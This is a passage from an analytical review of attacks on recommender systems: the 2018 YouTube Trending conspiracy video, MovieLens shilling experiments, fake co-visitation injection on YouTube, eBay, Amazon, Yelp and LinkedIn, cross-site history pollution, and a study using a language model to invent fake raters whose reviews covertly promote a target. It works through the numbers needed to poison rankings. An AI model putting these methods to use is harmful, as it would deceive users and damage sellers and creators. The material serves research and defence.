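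Even a large purchase of fake views would have been data poisoning only if YouTube had trained Trending's formula on user behaviour. If the formula was fixed, fake views would only have distorted a count, as one-star ratings distort an average. The published list of signals doesn't show whether the formula was trained. Poisoning could more plausibly have happened in the recommender, which does learn from viewing. Vice reported that people who watched the Hogg clip were likely to get recommendations for more videos of the same kind. Genuine viewers who watched several of these videos in a row could have caused this, and so could similar titles and descriptions.

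### Evidence of coordination

People did organise to spread the wider conspiracy theory. The Washington Post reviewed thousands of message-board posts in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald. Forty-seven minutes after news of the shooting broke, posters on 8chan, an anonymous board with few rules, were telling one another to look for crisis actors. Others later thanked the people who had found material about Hogg and urged them to keep going. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, told the newspaper that he called coordinated campaigns to make a video trend "4chan attacks", after the board where many began.

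The New York Times found that links to the video had proliferated on 4chan, and when it reached Trending, one user there started a thread headed "TRENDING IN THE USA". The thread shows that people on the board were pleased, but it can't show that they got the video onto the list, because it was started afterward.

The same New York Times report, which Quartz quotes at length, gives the best evidence on the other side. Its reporters interviewed the person who ran the account and concluded that the video had risen by the same roundabout route as an ordinary viral hit. It lacked the catchy headline or well-known presenter they would have expected in a video built to exploit YouTube's algorithms. It also spread through Twitter, Facebook and conspiracy sites, whose users needed no instructions from 4chan. One 8chan poster marvelled that so many people had produced so much material "with zero centrally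 planned coordination". This is weak evidence because the post is an anonymous boast, but it fits a loose crowd better than a centrally directed campaign.

The numbers reporters gathered aren't enough to settle the matter. CNN (2018) counted at least 121 mentions of Hogg in an archive of 4chan's politics board. That is far fewer than 200,000 views, but each post may have had many readers. *Life never matters in the DEMOCRATS MIND (2018)* found the crisis-actor claim among the popular conspiracy theories in retweeted posts by suspected bots. A bot that retweets a claim on Twitter doesn't add fake views on YouTube, though it may send real viewers there.

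Timing would provide better evidence. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) examined comments on 19,568 YouTube videos that 4chan's politics board had linked to. In a raid, comments on the video should rise and fall in step with posts in the thread, and hateful comments should become more frequent after the link appears. The press coverage of the Hogg video contains no comparable analysis. YouTube could also have checked which accounts watched the video and where they came from, but its public statement blamed the news footage and did not mention false views.

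Researchers have proved that another trending list, Twitter's, was manipulated. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) identified more than 19,000 fake trends, promoted by over 108,000 accounts. The accounts push a keyword together and then remove the activity, a pattern that a crowd of curious people would be very unlikely to produce. These attacks accounted for at least 20 per cent of the top ten global trends. The Hogg case lacks evidence of that quality. The most defensible reading is that hostile communities promoted the video early on, probably with real people doing much of the clicking, and that a larger audience then carried it to the top of the list.

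### How real viewers complete a small push

View counts don't show why people watched a video. Reason (2018) pointed out that nobody knew how many viewers of the crisis-actor videos believed them, how many came to laugh and how many left after 30 seconds, or how many of the shares came from trolls or bots. An MSNBC video of a Parkland student scornfully rejecting the theory had 94,000 views. A system that measures watch time instead of views would give less weight to people who left early, but an outraged viewer may well watch to the end and then send the link to friends.

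This is why an attacker may need only a little false feedback. For example, a list might admit any new video that gets at least 5,000 views an hour. A video is getting 4,000 an hour from real people, and someone adds 1,000 fake views in the first hour. The video makes the list, which brings it another 20,000 real views an hour. The fake views then stop, but the video stays on the list because it now gets 24,000 real views an hour. After six hours it has 124,000 real views instead of 24,000. The fake views are 0.8 per cent of the total, and deleting them at that point would not take the video off the list.

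More generally, let T be the threshold, r the real views per hour from elsewhere, and ℓ the extra real views per hour that the list supplies. The attacker has to provide T − r fake views in an hour to get the video listed. It then stays listed without help if

r + ℓ ≥ T.

In the example, the second condition would still hold if ℓ fell from 20,000 to 1,000. If the list brought in only 500 views an hour, the video would drop off as soon as the fake views stopped. The attack is cheap only for a video already close to the threshold. A video with 400 real views an hour would need 4,600 fake ones, which would cost more and be easier to spot. A false but gripping description helps by raising r at no cost.

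It is difficult to measure how many views a real trending list adds, because popular videos would keep gaining views anyway. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion (2023)* studied coordinated campaigns on Twitter. After a campaign pushed a topic onto the trending list, other users posted about it too, though the estimated effect weakened with time. The Hogg video's view count when it entered Trending is missing. If most of its 200,000 views came afterwards, YouTube's own list supplied most of the audience.

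### Changes to breaking news and the end of Trending

In 2017 YouTube had already begun to move authoritative news sources up in search results to improve its handling of breaking news, and hoaxes after the Las Vegas shooting that October added to the pressure. A month after Las Vegas, Fortune (2017) reported that a day after a shooting in Texas, searches about it still prominently returned unverified claims about the gunman's politics. After the Hogg video, YouTube conceded that in some circumstances the changes were "not working quickly enough". Speed is difficult because conspiracy theorists can upload a video within minutes, while a news organisation has to check its facts first.

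In March 2018, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, announced that text boxes from sites such as Wikipedia would appear below videos questioning well-established facts (Bergen, 2019, *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*). In July, YouTube addressed the speed problem more directly, saying it would show previews of written news articles in its US search results during the first hours of a major event, since journalists usually publish text before video. The company also expanded its Top News and Breaking News features, and it now prioritizes authoritative sources in search and in "Up next" recommendations about news events.

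Human review was harder to get right. YouTube told Gizmodo that people did not moderate Trending, and could not because it changed constantly (*YouTube Promoted a Conspiracy Theory Following a Mass Shooting, Again*). The later help page, however, describes staff in the United States and some other places as a "final filter". Fortune (2018) reported that in the weeks after Parkland, some of YouTube's moderators wrongly removed videos and whole channels belonging to right-wing and pro-gun publishers.

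YouTube closed Trending in July 2025. Android Authority's *YouTube is killing its Trending page a decade after its debut* (2025) gives the date as 21 July, whereas Goncalves and Ng give 1 July. In its announcement, the company blamed falling visits and the growth of many separate fan communities, and did not mention manipulation. Category charts, such as those for music videos and film trailers, have replaced Trending. They use nearly the same signals, including view count, growth and traffic from outside YouTube, but there is no obvious chart on which a misleading news clip could appear.

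YouTube now relies more on personalised recommendations to show people what is popular. A false video can still spread through these recommendations, but outsiders are less likely to notice. In 2018, a reporter could open Trending and see the same list as everyone else in the country, whereas a personalised homepage shows only what YouTube has chosen for the reporter's account.

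## Fake raters on MovieLens, 2004

In December 2002, Amazon investigated why its page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the televangelist Pat Robertson, recommended a gay sex manual. The manual appeared in a list headed "Customers who shopped for this item also shopped for these items". According to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, which carries CNET's report, Amazon removed the link and said that the pairing had not come from "hundreds of customers going to the same items while they were shopping".

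Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* therefore concluded that someone had tampered with the list. It also reported that the pranksters then moved on to another set of recommendations on the same page. Amazon's statement is stronger evidence of tampering than the odd pairing, because Amazon itself was also telling visitors to Robertson's page that customers who wear clothes shop for clean underwear. The statement did not say how many accounts were involved.

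Earlier that year, an author had used Amazon's new "Our Customers' Advice" feature to recommend her own obscure book over the site's bestsellers. Techdirt's *Customer Advice Troubles Amazon* (2002) repeats the story from The New York Times, along with message-board posts saying that Amazon had since quietly dropped the feature. This trick was cruder because the feature seems to have simply displayed what customers recommended.

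Lam and Riedl (2004) wrote in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* that Amazon had found its recommenders open to abuse at least twice. They cite a CNET story that is almost certainly the one about Robertson, and a Wired story that may be about the advice feature. They use "shilling" to mean attacking a recommender with fake profiles, and they wanted to measure how much damage it could do.

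### The invented film fans

Lam and Riedl belonged to the University of Minnesota research group that runs MovieLens, a website that recommends films based on its users' ratings. They added fake users to a data set of 999,799 ratings, from 1 to 5, that 7,463 users had given to 3,404 films. They picked 22 target films, ranging from one with no ratings to one with 2,654. In 24 experiments, they varied the recommendation method, the aim (promotion or demotion), the kind of fake profile and the number of fake users (25, 50 or 100).

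The "random" fake profiles drew their ratings from a bell curve centred on 3.6, roughly the average rating in the whole data set. The "average" profiles centred each rating on that film's average. Both types used a standard deviation of 1.1. All the fake profiles then gave the target films a 5 to promote them or a 1 to demote them.

An attacker can do this without seeing any real person's ratings. The average profiles require each film's average rating, but MovieLens showed those averages to its users, and the Internet Movie Database publishes similar figures.

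### How a fake becomes a trusted neighbour

Both recommendation methods in the experiment are nearest-neighbour methods, meaning that they predict a rating from the most similar users or films. The user-based version looks for people with similar taste. Its prediction for user u and film i is

p(u, i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u, v) · [r(v, i) − r̄(v)] / Σ |w(u, v)|.

Here r̄(u) is the user's average rating, and the sums run over the user's neighbours v. The method takes a weighted average of how far above or below their own averages the neighbours rated the film, and adds it to the user's average. The weight w is the Pearson correlation, which is close to 1 if two people's ratings rise and fall together from film to film and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For each film, this version uses at most 20 neighbours who have rated it and whose correlation with the user is at least 0.1.

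A profile that rates films near their averages does well on this measure because most people's ratings also follow the averages to some extent. Suppose that film averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.7, and that a genuine user's ratings scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.9. An average profile scatters around the same averages with a standard deviation of 1.1. If the two scatters are unrelated, the expected correlation is

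0.7² / √[(0.7² + 0.9²)(0.7² + 1.1²)] = 0.49 / √(1.30 × 1.70) ≈ 0.33,

which is comfortably above the cut-off. The fake has no taste of its own, yet it resembles nearly everybody a little.

A random profile has an expected correlation of zero with any user, but some correlate positively by chance. Across 100 films, the correlation between unrelated sets of ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so roughly one random profile in six would pass the cut-off for a given user. That gives about 16 neighbours from 100 fake profiles, but only four from 25.

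The method also reduces the weight of anyone who shares fewer than 50 rated films with the user, multiplying it by the number shared divided by 50. This is meant to stop people from becoming neighbours by coincidence. In earlier research, fakes that rated only a few films had done poorly against it, so Lam and Riedl had theirs rate every film in the system. A genuine user with a correlation of 0.5 over ten shared films gets a weight of only 0.1, well below the fake's 0.33.

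Suppose a user whose average rating is 3.5 has four genuine neighbours who have seen an obscure film, and each rated it half a point below their own average. The method predicts 3.0. If 16 fake neighbours with the same weight as the genuine ones and an average rating of 3.5 each give the film a 5, the prediction rises to 3.5 + (4 × −0.5 + 16 × 1.5) / 20 = 4.6. A popular film's prediction would be harder to change because hundreds of genuine raters compete for the same 20 places.

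The item-based method compares films instead of people. It finds the 20 films most similar to the target among those the user has rated, and takes a weighted average of the user's own ratings of them. Two films count as similar if people who rate one above their personal average tend to do the same for the other. A fake rating of 5 therefore never enters the average and can only change which films count as similar. If the user rated none of the 20 films above 4, the prediction can't exceed 4.

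Amazon used the item-based approach, which its report *Amazon.com Recommendations* (2003) calls "item-to-item collaborative filtering". Similarity methods are still in use. *The Like Trap* (2026) describes similarity scoring based on likes as a well-documented part of real systems and cites publications from Pinterest and Twitter, among others.

### What reached users' lists

Earlier researchers had mostly measured how far an attack moved the predicted rating. Lam and Riedl thought this measure could be misleading, because a film that rises from 2 to 3 still won't be recommended to anyone, while one that rises from 4 to 5 probably will. They therefore also counted the target films that would appear in each user's top 40, splitting ties evenly. They chose 40 because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films.

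With 100 fake profiles, the results were as follows.

| Attack | User-based: predicted rating | User-based: places in top 40 | Item-based: predicted rating | Item-based: places in top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, average profiles | +1.30 | +1,918% | +0.47 | +117% |
| Promotion, random profiles | +0.83 | +1,649% | +0.07 | +229% |
| Demotion, average profiles | −0.96 | −75% | −0.36 | −71% |
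| Demotion, random profiles | −0.76 | −32% | +0.09 | +333% |

The 1,918 per cent increase was from a low base. Under the user-based method, the average user's top 40 contained 0.57 target films before the attack and about 11.5 afterwards. There were 22 targets, so a typical one appeared in about 3 per cent of users' lists before the attack and about 52 per cent after it. Only 25 average profiles were needed for most of that effect, and they increased the number of targets in the top 40 by 1,286 per cent.

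Under the item-based method, the same 100 profiles raised the number of target films in a list from 0.24 to about 0.5, which an attacker might not consider worth the trouble. Lam and Riedl advised websites to prefer this method. Its advantage was mainly against promotion, though, since average profiles removed about as large a share of the targets from users' lists under either method. (There were few to remove in either case.)

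The strangest result is in the last row, where 100 random profiles that gave the target films the lowest possible rating caused the item-based method to recommend those films far more often. Lam and Riedl were unsure why. In small examples, they found that an attack could push a film up for some users and down for others, and they suggested that such reversals may explain the increase.

The random profiles increased the targets' places in the lists whether they gave the targets high or low ratings, which suggests that the direction of the rating hardly mattered. The way the method works may explain this. An average profile that gives the target a 1 also tends to give low ratings to unpopular films, so the target becomes more similar to films that people dislike. A random profile gives low ratings to good and bad films alike, so it changes the similarities in no particular direction. A film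 that started with almost no places in the lists is more likely to gain places from such changes than to lose them.

### Why an accuracy check misses the attack

Companies usually test a recommender by hiding some genuine ratings, having the model predict them and calculating the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings. In Lam and Riedl's experiments, no attack raised this error by more than 0.023 of a point. The promotion attack that filled more than a quarter of users' lists raised it by 0.019.

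The error hardly moves because it is an average over every film, and the target films contribute very little to it. All 22 together had 10,010 ratings, or 1 per cent of the data. Making each of those predictions worse by 1.3 points would raise the overall error by only 0.013. The 18 least-rated targets had 1,914 ratings between them, so even if the model missed every one by four points, the most a five-point scale allows, the error would rise by less than 0.008. (The increases in the experiment were somewhat larger, so the fakes probably also disturbed predictions for other films.)

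The check also leaves out the people the attack is meant to reach. When the system recommends a target film to someone who has never rated it, there is no actual rating to compare with the prediction.

An increase of 0.02 is comparable to the differences researchers treat as significant when comparing algorithms, so a company watching for sudden jumps might notice it. Lam and Riedl concluded that their evidence neither supported nor refuted the claim that standard measures miss these attacks.

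They also admitted that their fakes would be easy to catch another way, because each had rated thousands of films. One hundred fakes made up only 1.3 per cent of the accounts but supplied about a quarter of all the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that measuring accuracy is a poor way to detect an attack, but it provides little evidence about whether an attack this strong could stay hidden from someone who inspected the accounts.

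Real users might not notice the attack either, and could add to it. In an earlier experiment that Lam and Riedl cite, Cosley and colleagues showed people predicted ratings that had been manipulated, and found that people's own ratings tended to shift towards the predictions. If the same happens after an attack, real users will supply some of the high ratings that keep the promoted film near the top.

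### Films with few ratings

Under the user-based method, an attack with 100 average profiles increased a film's appearances in the top 40 more when the film had fewer ratings. The number of ratings accounted for 87 per cent of the variation between films. This is expected with a limit of 20 neighbours, since a film with seven genuine raters leaves at least 13 places free. A colleague of Lam and Riedl suspected that 20 was too few, so they repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours, and the attacks worked slightly better. A larger neighbourhood has room for all the fake profiles, while an obscure film still has few genuine raters.

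The pattern did not hold under the item-based method. Under both methods, a film's number of ratings was only weakly related to how far its predicted rating moved, which depended more on how well people already liked the film. Lam and Riedl had also expected films that divided opinion to be easier to manipulate, but found no sign that they were.

New films have few ratings and are the ones a distributor would most like to promote. A long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people frequently used fake ratings to promote new films on the site, and his suspicions partly prompted the study. Lam and Riedl looked hard for suspicious ratings of new films and found none.

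Protecting users' privacy could make the problem worse. A service that keeps as little information as possible about each person may have so few ratings per item that every item is vulnerable, as Lam and Riedl point out in *Privacy, Shilling, and The Value of Information in Recommender Systems*. They also note that authors had reviewed their own books on Amazon under pseudonyms. Amazon responded with a "Real Name" label for reviewers who chose to identify themselves. Honest reviewers could still stay anonymous, but readers had less reason to trust them.

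### Raters written by a language model

Nobody watches 3,404 films and rates them all near the average, so a profile that does this looks fake. Later researchers used optimisation to make more convincing profiles, but they usually needed real users' ratings to do so. A language model is another way to make them, because it can already predict roughly what sort of person buys a gaming monitor and what else that person might buy.

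*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, built with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model uses the target's title and category to describe the product, then invents a person who would love it, with an age, an occupation, interests and reviewing habits. A second prompt has the model check whether this person really would prefer the product, and the model starts again if not. It then picks a varied subset from a pool of such characters so that the fakes don't all behave alike.

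Each character gives the target a top rating and then browses. The recommender shows it a batch of products, and the model predicts which ones the character would pick and how it would rate them, based on the character's most recent ratings and its ratings of similar products. The character therefore builds up a consistent history without access to the service's ratings or even their averages.

The model also writes reviews that advertise the target without naming it. Suppose the target is a large curved monitor and the character is reviewing a game controller. A first draft praises the controller's feel and portability. The model then identifies features the two products share and rewrites the review to call the controller one of the best "peripheral devices" and "deeply immersive". A recommender that uses review text may then predict that people who like the controller would also like the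 monitor.

Gu and colleagues tested the language-model attack on a year of Amazon ratings and reviews for books, car products and pet supplies. They added one fake user for every 20 real ones and promoted ten randomly chosen products in each category. Two of the recommenders they attacked learn from ratings alone, through matrix factorisation (which predicts ratings by giving each user and item a short list of learned numbers and multiplying them), and two also read reviews. They compared the attack with rule-based ones, including versions of Lam and Riedl's random and average profiles, by measuring the change in predicted rating and the share of users with the target in their top ten. The language-model attack came first in 21 of 24 comparisons.

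Some of those wins were very narrow. Against the simpler ratings-only recommender, the attack put the target book in the top ten for 18.91 per cent of users. An old method that gives top ratings to bestsellers and the lowest rating to random other books reached 18.86 per cent, and average profiles reached 6.9 per cent. For pet supplies, the old method did better than the attack, with 11.6 per cent compared with 9.3 per cent.

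Recommenders that use reviews were much harder to manipulate. The attack's best result for books was 1.12 per cent of users, against 0.74 per cent for the strongest rival. For car products it was 0.32 per cent, about what a product would get if the system picked ten at random from a catalogue of 3,090. The reviews did help where the attack worked. Without them, the result for books fell from 1.12 to 0.72 per cent, and with ordinary reviews that didn't use the target's features it was 0.78 per cent.

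Two existing detection methods were worse at finding these fakes than at finding any of the others. But both rely mainly on ratings, and Gu and colleagues did not test whether a detector could recognise the reviews as machine-written. The attack also tended to work better on the least active fifth of users, probably because the system has less data about them to outweigh the fakes.

The data sets were small, partly because of the cost of running the language model, which makes the attack look stronger than it might be on a large store. The average book had about 12 genuine ratings or reviews, while the attack added around 172 fake users who all gave the target top marks. Gu and colleagues also had to simulate how the service would show products to the fake users by assuming that popular products appear more often. The language model generates a believable history, but the attacker still has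 to obtain the 172 accounts and keep them open long enough to use it.

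## Fake viewing sessions on YouTube, 2017

An attacker doesn't always need fake profiles with long rating histories, because some recommendation lists depend only on which pages people visit in one sitting, and many sites let anyone visit a page without an account. A co-visitation occurs when the same user visits two items in one session, and a co-visitation recommender treats it as a sign that the items belong together. The Amazon list that paired Pat Robertson's book with a sex manual was of this general kind.

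Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, used a script to create false co-visits on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, and changed recommendations on all five. YouTube has since rebuilt its recommender, so their result doesn't show how vulnerable the site is today.

### How co-visits become recommendations

The recommender stores its counts in a co-visitation graph. Each item i is a point labelled with its total number of visits, w(i). A line joins two items if at least one person has visited both, and carries the number of co-visits, w(i, j). When somebody opens item i, the system scores the items joined to it and lists those with the highest scores. YouTube's engineers described their version in *The YouTube video recommendation system* (2010), and Yang and colleagues give its score as

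s(i, j) = w(i, j) / (w(i) · w(j)).

Without the division, a music video that half the site's users have watched would be recommended beside almost every other video. But the division also favours videos with few views. If two videos each have 50 co-visits with the one on screen, and one has 1,000 visits in total while the other has 100,000, the first scores a hundred times higher. YouTube therefore left out videos whose total visits fell below a popularity threshold.

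All candidates for a list have the same w(i), so their order depends only on w(i, j) / w(j). This is the share of candidate j's visits that happened in the same session as a visit to i, the video on screen. An obscure video can reach a high share with very few co-visits.

### Three fake co-visits

Suppose an attacker wants the target to appear beside a particular video, called the anchor, which has 5,000 visits. The last video on the anchor's list has 20,000 visits and 50 co-visits with the anchor, a share of 0.25 per cent. The target has 1,000 visits and no co-visits with the anchor. Each fake session adds one to the target's co-visits and one to its total, so after m of them it overtakes the rival if

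m / (1,000 + m) > 50 / 20,000.

This works out as m > 2.51, so three fake co-visits are enough. The number needed depends on the target's popularity but not on the anchor's 5,000 visits. A target with 100,000 visits would need 251 fake co-visits. A target with 100 visits would need only one, but it would probably fall below the popularity threshold, which Yang and colleagues set at 500 in their simulations. Fake visits also count towards this threshold, so an attacker can push a new video over it.

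Amazon's published method divides by the square root of w(i) · w(j), which penalises popular items less. Under that formula, the same target would need 12 fake co-visits.

The figure of three fake co-visits applies to an attack on a single anchor. Every fake visit adds to the target's total and so lowers its share at all the other anchors. To appear beside 200 anchors like this one, the target would need six fake co-visits with each, or 1,200 altogether. If each session includes only one anchor, the target's shares can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so it could never beat the rivals at 400 such anchors by this method. Yang and colleagues' equations calculate the number of fake co-visits needed for each anchor as if there were none for the others, so they somewhat underestimate the number needed for a large attack.

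An attacker with a limited number of fake co-visits also has to choose anchors. Each anchor requires a certain number of fake co-visits and has a value, which Yang and colleagues estimate from its past popularity. The best choice is the set with the highest total value that stays within the attacker's limit. In simulations with 100,000 items, this method did much better than starting with the most popular items or picking anchors at random. An attacker who knew all the counts succeeded at every chosen anchor, while one who could see only the recommendation lists gained almost a third as much exposure.

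### Three weeks on YouTube

For the live test, Yang and colleagues collected the titles, view counts and recommendation lists of about 100,000 YouTube videos. They picked 20 of these at random to promote and 20 to demote. They looked for anchor videos on similar subjects with 500 to 10,000 views, because very popular anchors would have needed more computing power than their single eight-core computer had.

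The program spent about a week estimating the numbers it couldn't access, then attacked for three weeks. Every 12 hours it checked the results and replaced any anchors that weren't working. The lists changed 24 to 48 hours after the fake visits.

By the end, the 20 promoted videos appeared beside an average of more than 200 others each, and the attack had succeeded at more than half of the chosen anchors. For each promoted video, the anchors where the attack succeeded had over 600,000 past views in total. If those views had built up over two years, the anchors would together get about 800 views a day, with the promoted video shown as one of several suggestions. Yang and colleagues measured places in suggestion lists and did not report how many extra views the promoted videos received.

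Demoting a video took more effort than promoting one, because an attacker can't delete genuine co-visits and can only remove a video from a list by raising others above it. To push the fifth of nine videos off the list, the attacker has to raise the five ranked immediately below it, including the one just outside the list. The uploaders of those five videos benefit without knowing about the attack.

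Yang and colleagues also tried to influence the recommendations shown to particular users. They set up 25 accounts as stand-ins for victims and used each to watch up to 100 random videos, like some of them, or subscribe to their channels. The attack used only the accounts' lists of likes and subscriptions, which YouTube showed publicly at the time. With more fake co-visits, the target video appeared in the recommendations of more of the 25 accounts.

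The slides for the paper class these attacks as data poisoning. The fake sessions change the co-visitation graph for every visitor, and that graph is everything this kind of recommender has learned about which videos go together. The scoring formula is fixed, so there is no learned weight to corrupt, unlike in the example of the thirty false preferences.

### Why YouTube took more than three

The live test needed far more fake co-visits than the worked example suggests. The program made about 2,400 every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 in three weeks. The paper doesn't make clear whether this rate was for all the targets together or for each one. Its chart of the number of fake co-visits needed per anchor has a scale that runs up to 1,000.

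Some rivals are much stronger than the one in the example. If 2,000 of the rival's 20,000 visits had been co-visits with the anchor, as might happen with two episodes of one series, the target would need 112 fakes instead of three. Yang and colleagues found that popular anchors required more fakes because the videos listed beside them also tended to be popular and to share many co-visits with them.

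An outsider also can't see how many co-visits a rival has. In the example, the attacker would know only that the anchor had 5,000 visits and the rival 20,000. In the worst case, all 5,000 visits to the anchor were co-visits with the rival, and the attacker would need 334 fakes. Yang and colleagues' program started from cautious estimates like this and stopped when the target appeared in the list. But because of a delay of a day or two, it had probably often passed the necessary number before the target appeared.

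The formula was probably not the whole system either. In *Up Next*, a paper from Google, Bendersky, Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues (2014) explain that co-visit data is "very sparse and noisy" for new and little-watched videos. They therefore also matched videos by topic, using sources such as descriptions, keywords and playlist names. In a live experiment on YouTube, the combination did better than co-visits alone, especially for fresh videos. Their topic score also used a video's age, uploader, popularity and likes. If YouTube was still using something similar during the attack, some of the videos competing with the target were recommended because of their topics, and extra co-visits might not have displaced them. YouTube may also have discarded some of the fake visits.

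### The other four services

eBay was harder to manipulate than YouTube. The attack found fewer suitable anchors there and succeeded at a smaller proportion of them. Yang and colleagues put this down to eBay hiding its view counts, which forced them to guess popularity from purchases and reviews and to waste fakes on failed attempts. That is plausible, but eBay also gave much more weight to visits from registered users, and its formula was not public, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hidden counts.

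Amazon showed its list of products that people also viewed only for items with few recent sales. Once an item sold more than about five times within a certain period, Amazon replaced that list with one based on purchases, and faking purchases would have cost money. Some successfully attacked anchors lost their viewing lists this way during the test, and Yang and colleagues left them out of the results.

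Yelp's list had only three slots, and a restaurant could appear only beside others in the same city. The attack still placed each target beside more than 20 restaurants on average. Some entries never changed, possibly because those restaurants had paid for their slots. On LinkedIn, where the listed items were people, the attack used five real members' accounts and a pool of about 1,200 people, and it added about 15 appearances per target.

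eBay's results led Yang and colleagues to suggest that sites show view counts in coarse ranges. A video with 3,827 views might appear as "3500+" or, more coarsely, as "2000+". In a simulation with ranges 2,000 views wide, the attack gained about 40 per cent less exposure, leaving an attacker who could see the ranges little better off than one who saw no counts at all.

They tested this only in simulation, and in a severe form. The simulated items had between 100 and 20,000 visits, and at least 95 per cent of them would have fallen below 2,000 and looked the same. Even then, more than half of the attack's effect remained. An attacker can still watch the recommendation lists to see whether the fake visits are working.

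### The 2013 attack on one person's history

Four years earlier, in *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) had attacked YouTube's recommendations by changing one victim's viewing history, leaving the shared graph mostly unchanged. When the victim opened a web page that the attacker controlled, the page made the victim's browser send requests to YouTube in the background, a technique called cross-site request forgery. YouTube then added videos the victim had never watched to the viewing history, and its recommender suggested related videos, which were the ones the attacker wanted to promote.

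The attack worked every time on new accounts. Xing and colleagues promoted 100 popular channels, and the chosen videos took both personalised places beside all 114 test videos. The attack also worked on 14 of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, who saw a promoted video beside each of three videos they chose to watch. It tended to work less well on accounts with longer histories, but it succeeded nearly 80 per cent of the time on one with almost 3,500 earlier views.

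Similar attacks worked on Amazon and Google. About 78 per cent of the bestselling Amazon products tested reached the victim's homepage, but only 5 per cent of gift cards did. On Google, planting a few search terms in the victim's history moved 371 of 846 first-page results higher. The effect lasted for at most four searches or ten minutes. A longer-lasting attack, which planted more terms, raised 17 per cent of the first-page results it targeted.

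*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) distinguishes the two methods by when they act. Poisoning happens at "training time", when the system learns from everyone's behaviour, while history pollution happens at "testing time", when a trained system makes suggestions for one person. An attacker who pollutes histories has to reach each victim separately, whereas Yang and colleagues' fake viewing sessions affected anyone who opened an anchor video.

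One of Xing and colleagues' experiments altered the shared graph. They uploaded two new videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. It took only about 65 viewings to create a link strong enough for YouTube to recommend the second video to an account with the first in its history. Because the volunteers were real people, the experiment did not test whether YouTube would have detected views generated by a script.

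### Experiments on other people's websites

Yang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no way to get their results without affecting the real services. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies, and confirmed that the research was exempt from review by an ethics board. They described the risk to users as seeing some items recommended because of the attack.

The experiments also affected the people whose work was being recommended. The 20 promoted videos each gained more than 200 recommendation places, taking over 4,000 from other videos. The researchers also pushed another 20 videos down and ran similar attacks on eBay sellers and Yelp restaurants, which depend on being seen. None of the people affected had agreed to take part, and only the companies could delete the false co-visits afterwards. The harm to any one person was probably slight, because the targets were random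 and the anchors had small audiences, but nobody measured it.

In their small experiment, Xing and colleagues uploaded both the target and the anchor videos themselves. This affects far fewer strangers, but it can't show how an attack fares against established competing videos. In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) collected recommendations from live websites to build a surrogate model but, for ethical reasons, attacked only stored data sets.

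Testing attacks on stored data protects the public, but it leaves out the staff who look for fraud on a live platform. *IndirectAD* (2025), a more recent study of poisoning with few fake accounts, acknowledges that it does not test its attack against all of a platform's defences, such as bot detection and the cost of registering accounts. Companies could run such tests on copies of their own systems, but outsiders would depend on them to publish the results.

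### YouTube since the test

In a later public test on live platforms, reported in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) spent a week making anonymous fake co-visits between the videos in each of 100 YouTube pairs. In seven pairs, the target video then appeared beside its anchor for everyone. The same method worked for 41 of 50 pairs on 360 App Market, a Chinese app store, for 15 of 50 on the shopping site Taobao, and for none of 50 on Yelp.

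Seven per cent is far below the majority that Yang and colleagues achieved, but differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. The later test gave each target only one anchor and did not favour obscure anchors. Its anchors averaged 2.43 million views, while the seven that worked averaged 75,700. Zhang and colleagues suggest that YouTube was detecting some of the fake sessions, and that their choice of popular videos also lowered the rate.

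When nine logged-in accounts co-visited the videos, the targets appeared for those accounts about 68 per cent of the time, mostly because of personalisation. In another trial, the nine accounts liked and commented on both videos in each of 100 pairs, and 15 targets then appeared for everyone. This was twice the success rate of the anonymous visits, so YouTube may have given more weight to likes and comments.

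By then YouTube was moving away from the formula. Yang and colleagues noted that Google had published a recommender based on deep learning, and they didn't know whether their attack would work on it. A Pew Research Center study suggests that by 2018 YouTube no longer favoured obscure videos. Pew followed chains of recommendations 174,117 times, and Tubefilter's *YouTube’s Recommendation Algorithm Suggests Increasingly Longer Videos, Study Finds* (2018) reports that only 5 per cent of the recommended videos had fewer than 50,000 views, while 64 per cent had over a million. Every anchor in the 2017 attack had 10,000 views or fewer, so Pew's findings may not apply to the recommendations shown beside such videos.

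YouTube has also trained a model to predict how each viewer would rate a video in a satisfaction survey. An attacker can get a video into more sessions without improving its predicted rating.

The newest systems rely less on a video's past views. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) describes YouTube models that represent videos by "Semantic IDs", codes derived from their content, so that similar videos have similar codes. The model that ranks suggestions beside a video uses the codes of the candidate, the video on screen and the viewer's earlier videos. The tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) lists better handling of new items among the benefits of such codes. The system can therefore suggest a new video beside suitable ones before anyone has watched it, and a few false co-visits should have less effect than they did when the system had no other information about the video.

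YouTube's Gemini-based model still learns from viewing sequences, so fake sessions could enter its training data. The 2017 figures do not show how many an attacker would need now.

Fraudsters use the same idea in online shops. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called "Ride Item's Coattails", in which fake clicks tie a low-quality product to a popular one so that the shop recommends them together. The attack relies on popular items, which Yang and colleagues avoided on YouTube because attacking them took too many resources.

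## Fake users designed by optimisation, 2016 to 2026

The fake users of 2004 followed a simple rule, such as rating every film near its average. Later researchers began to compute the ratings with a program. They give it a copy of the recommender, a target item and a limit on the number of fake users, and it adjusts the fake ratings until the copy recommends the target to as many people as possible. Some of these attacks get the target recommended to most users, while others get it recommended to fewer real users than the number of fake ones they use.

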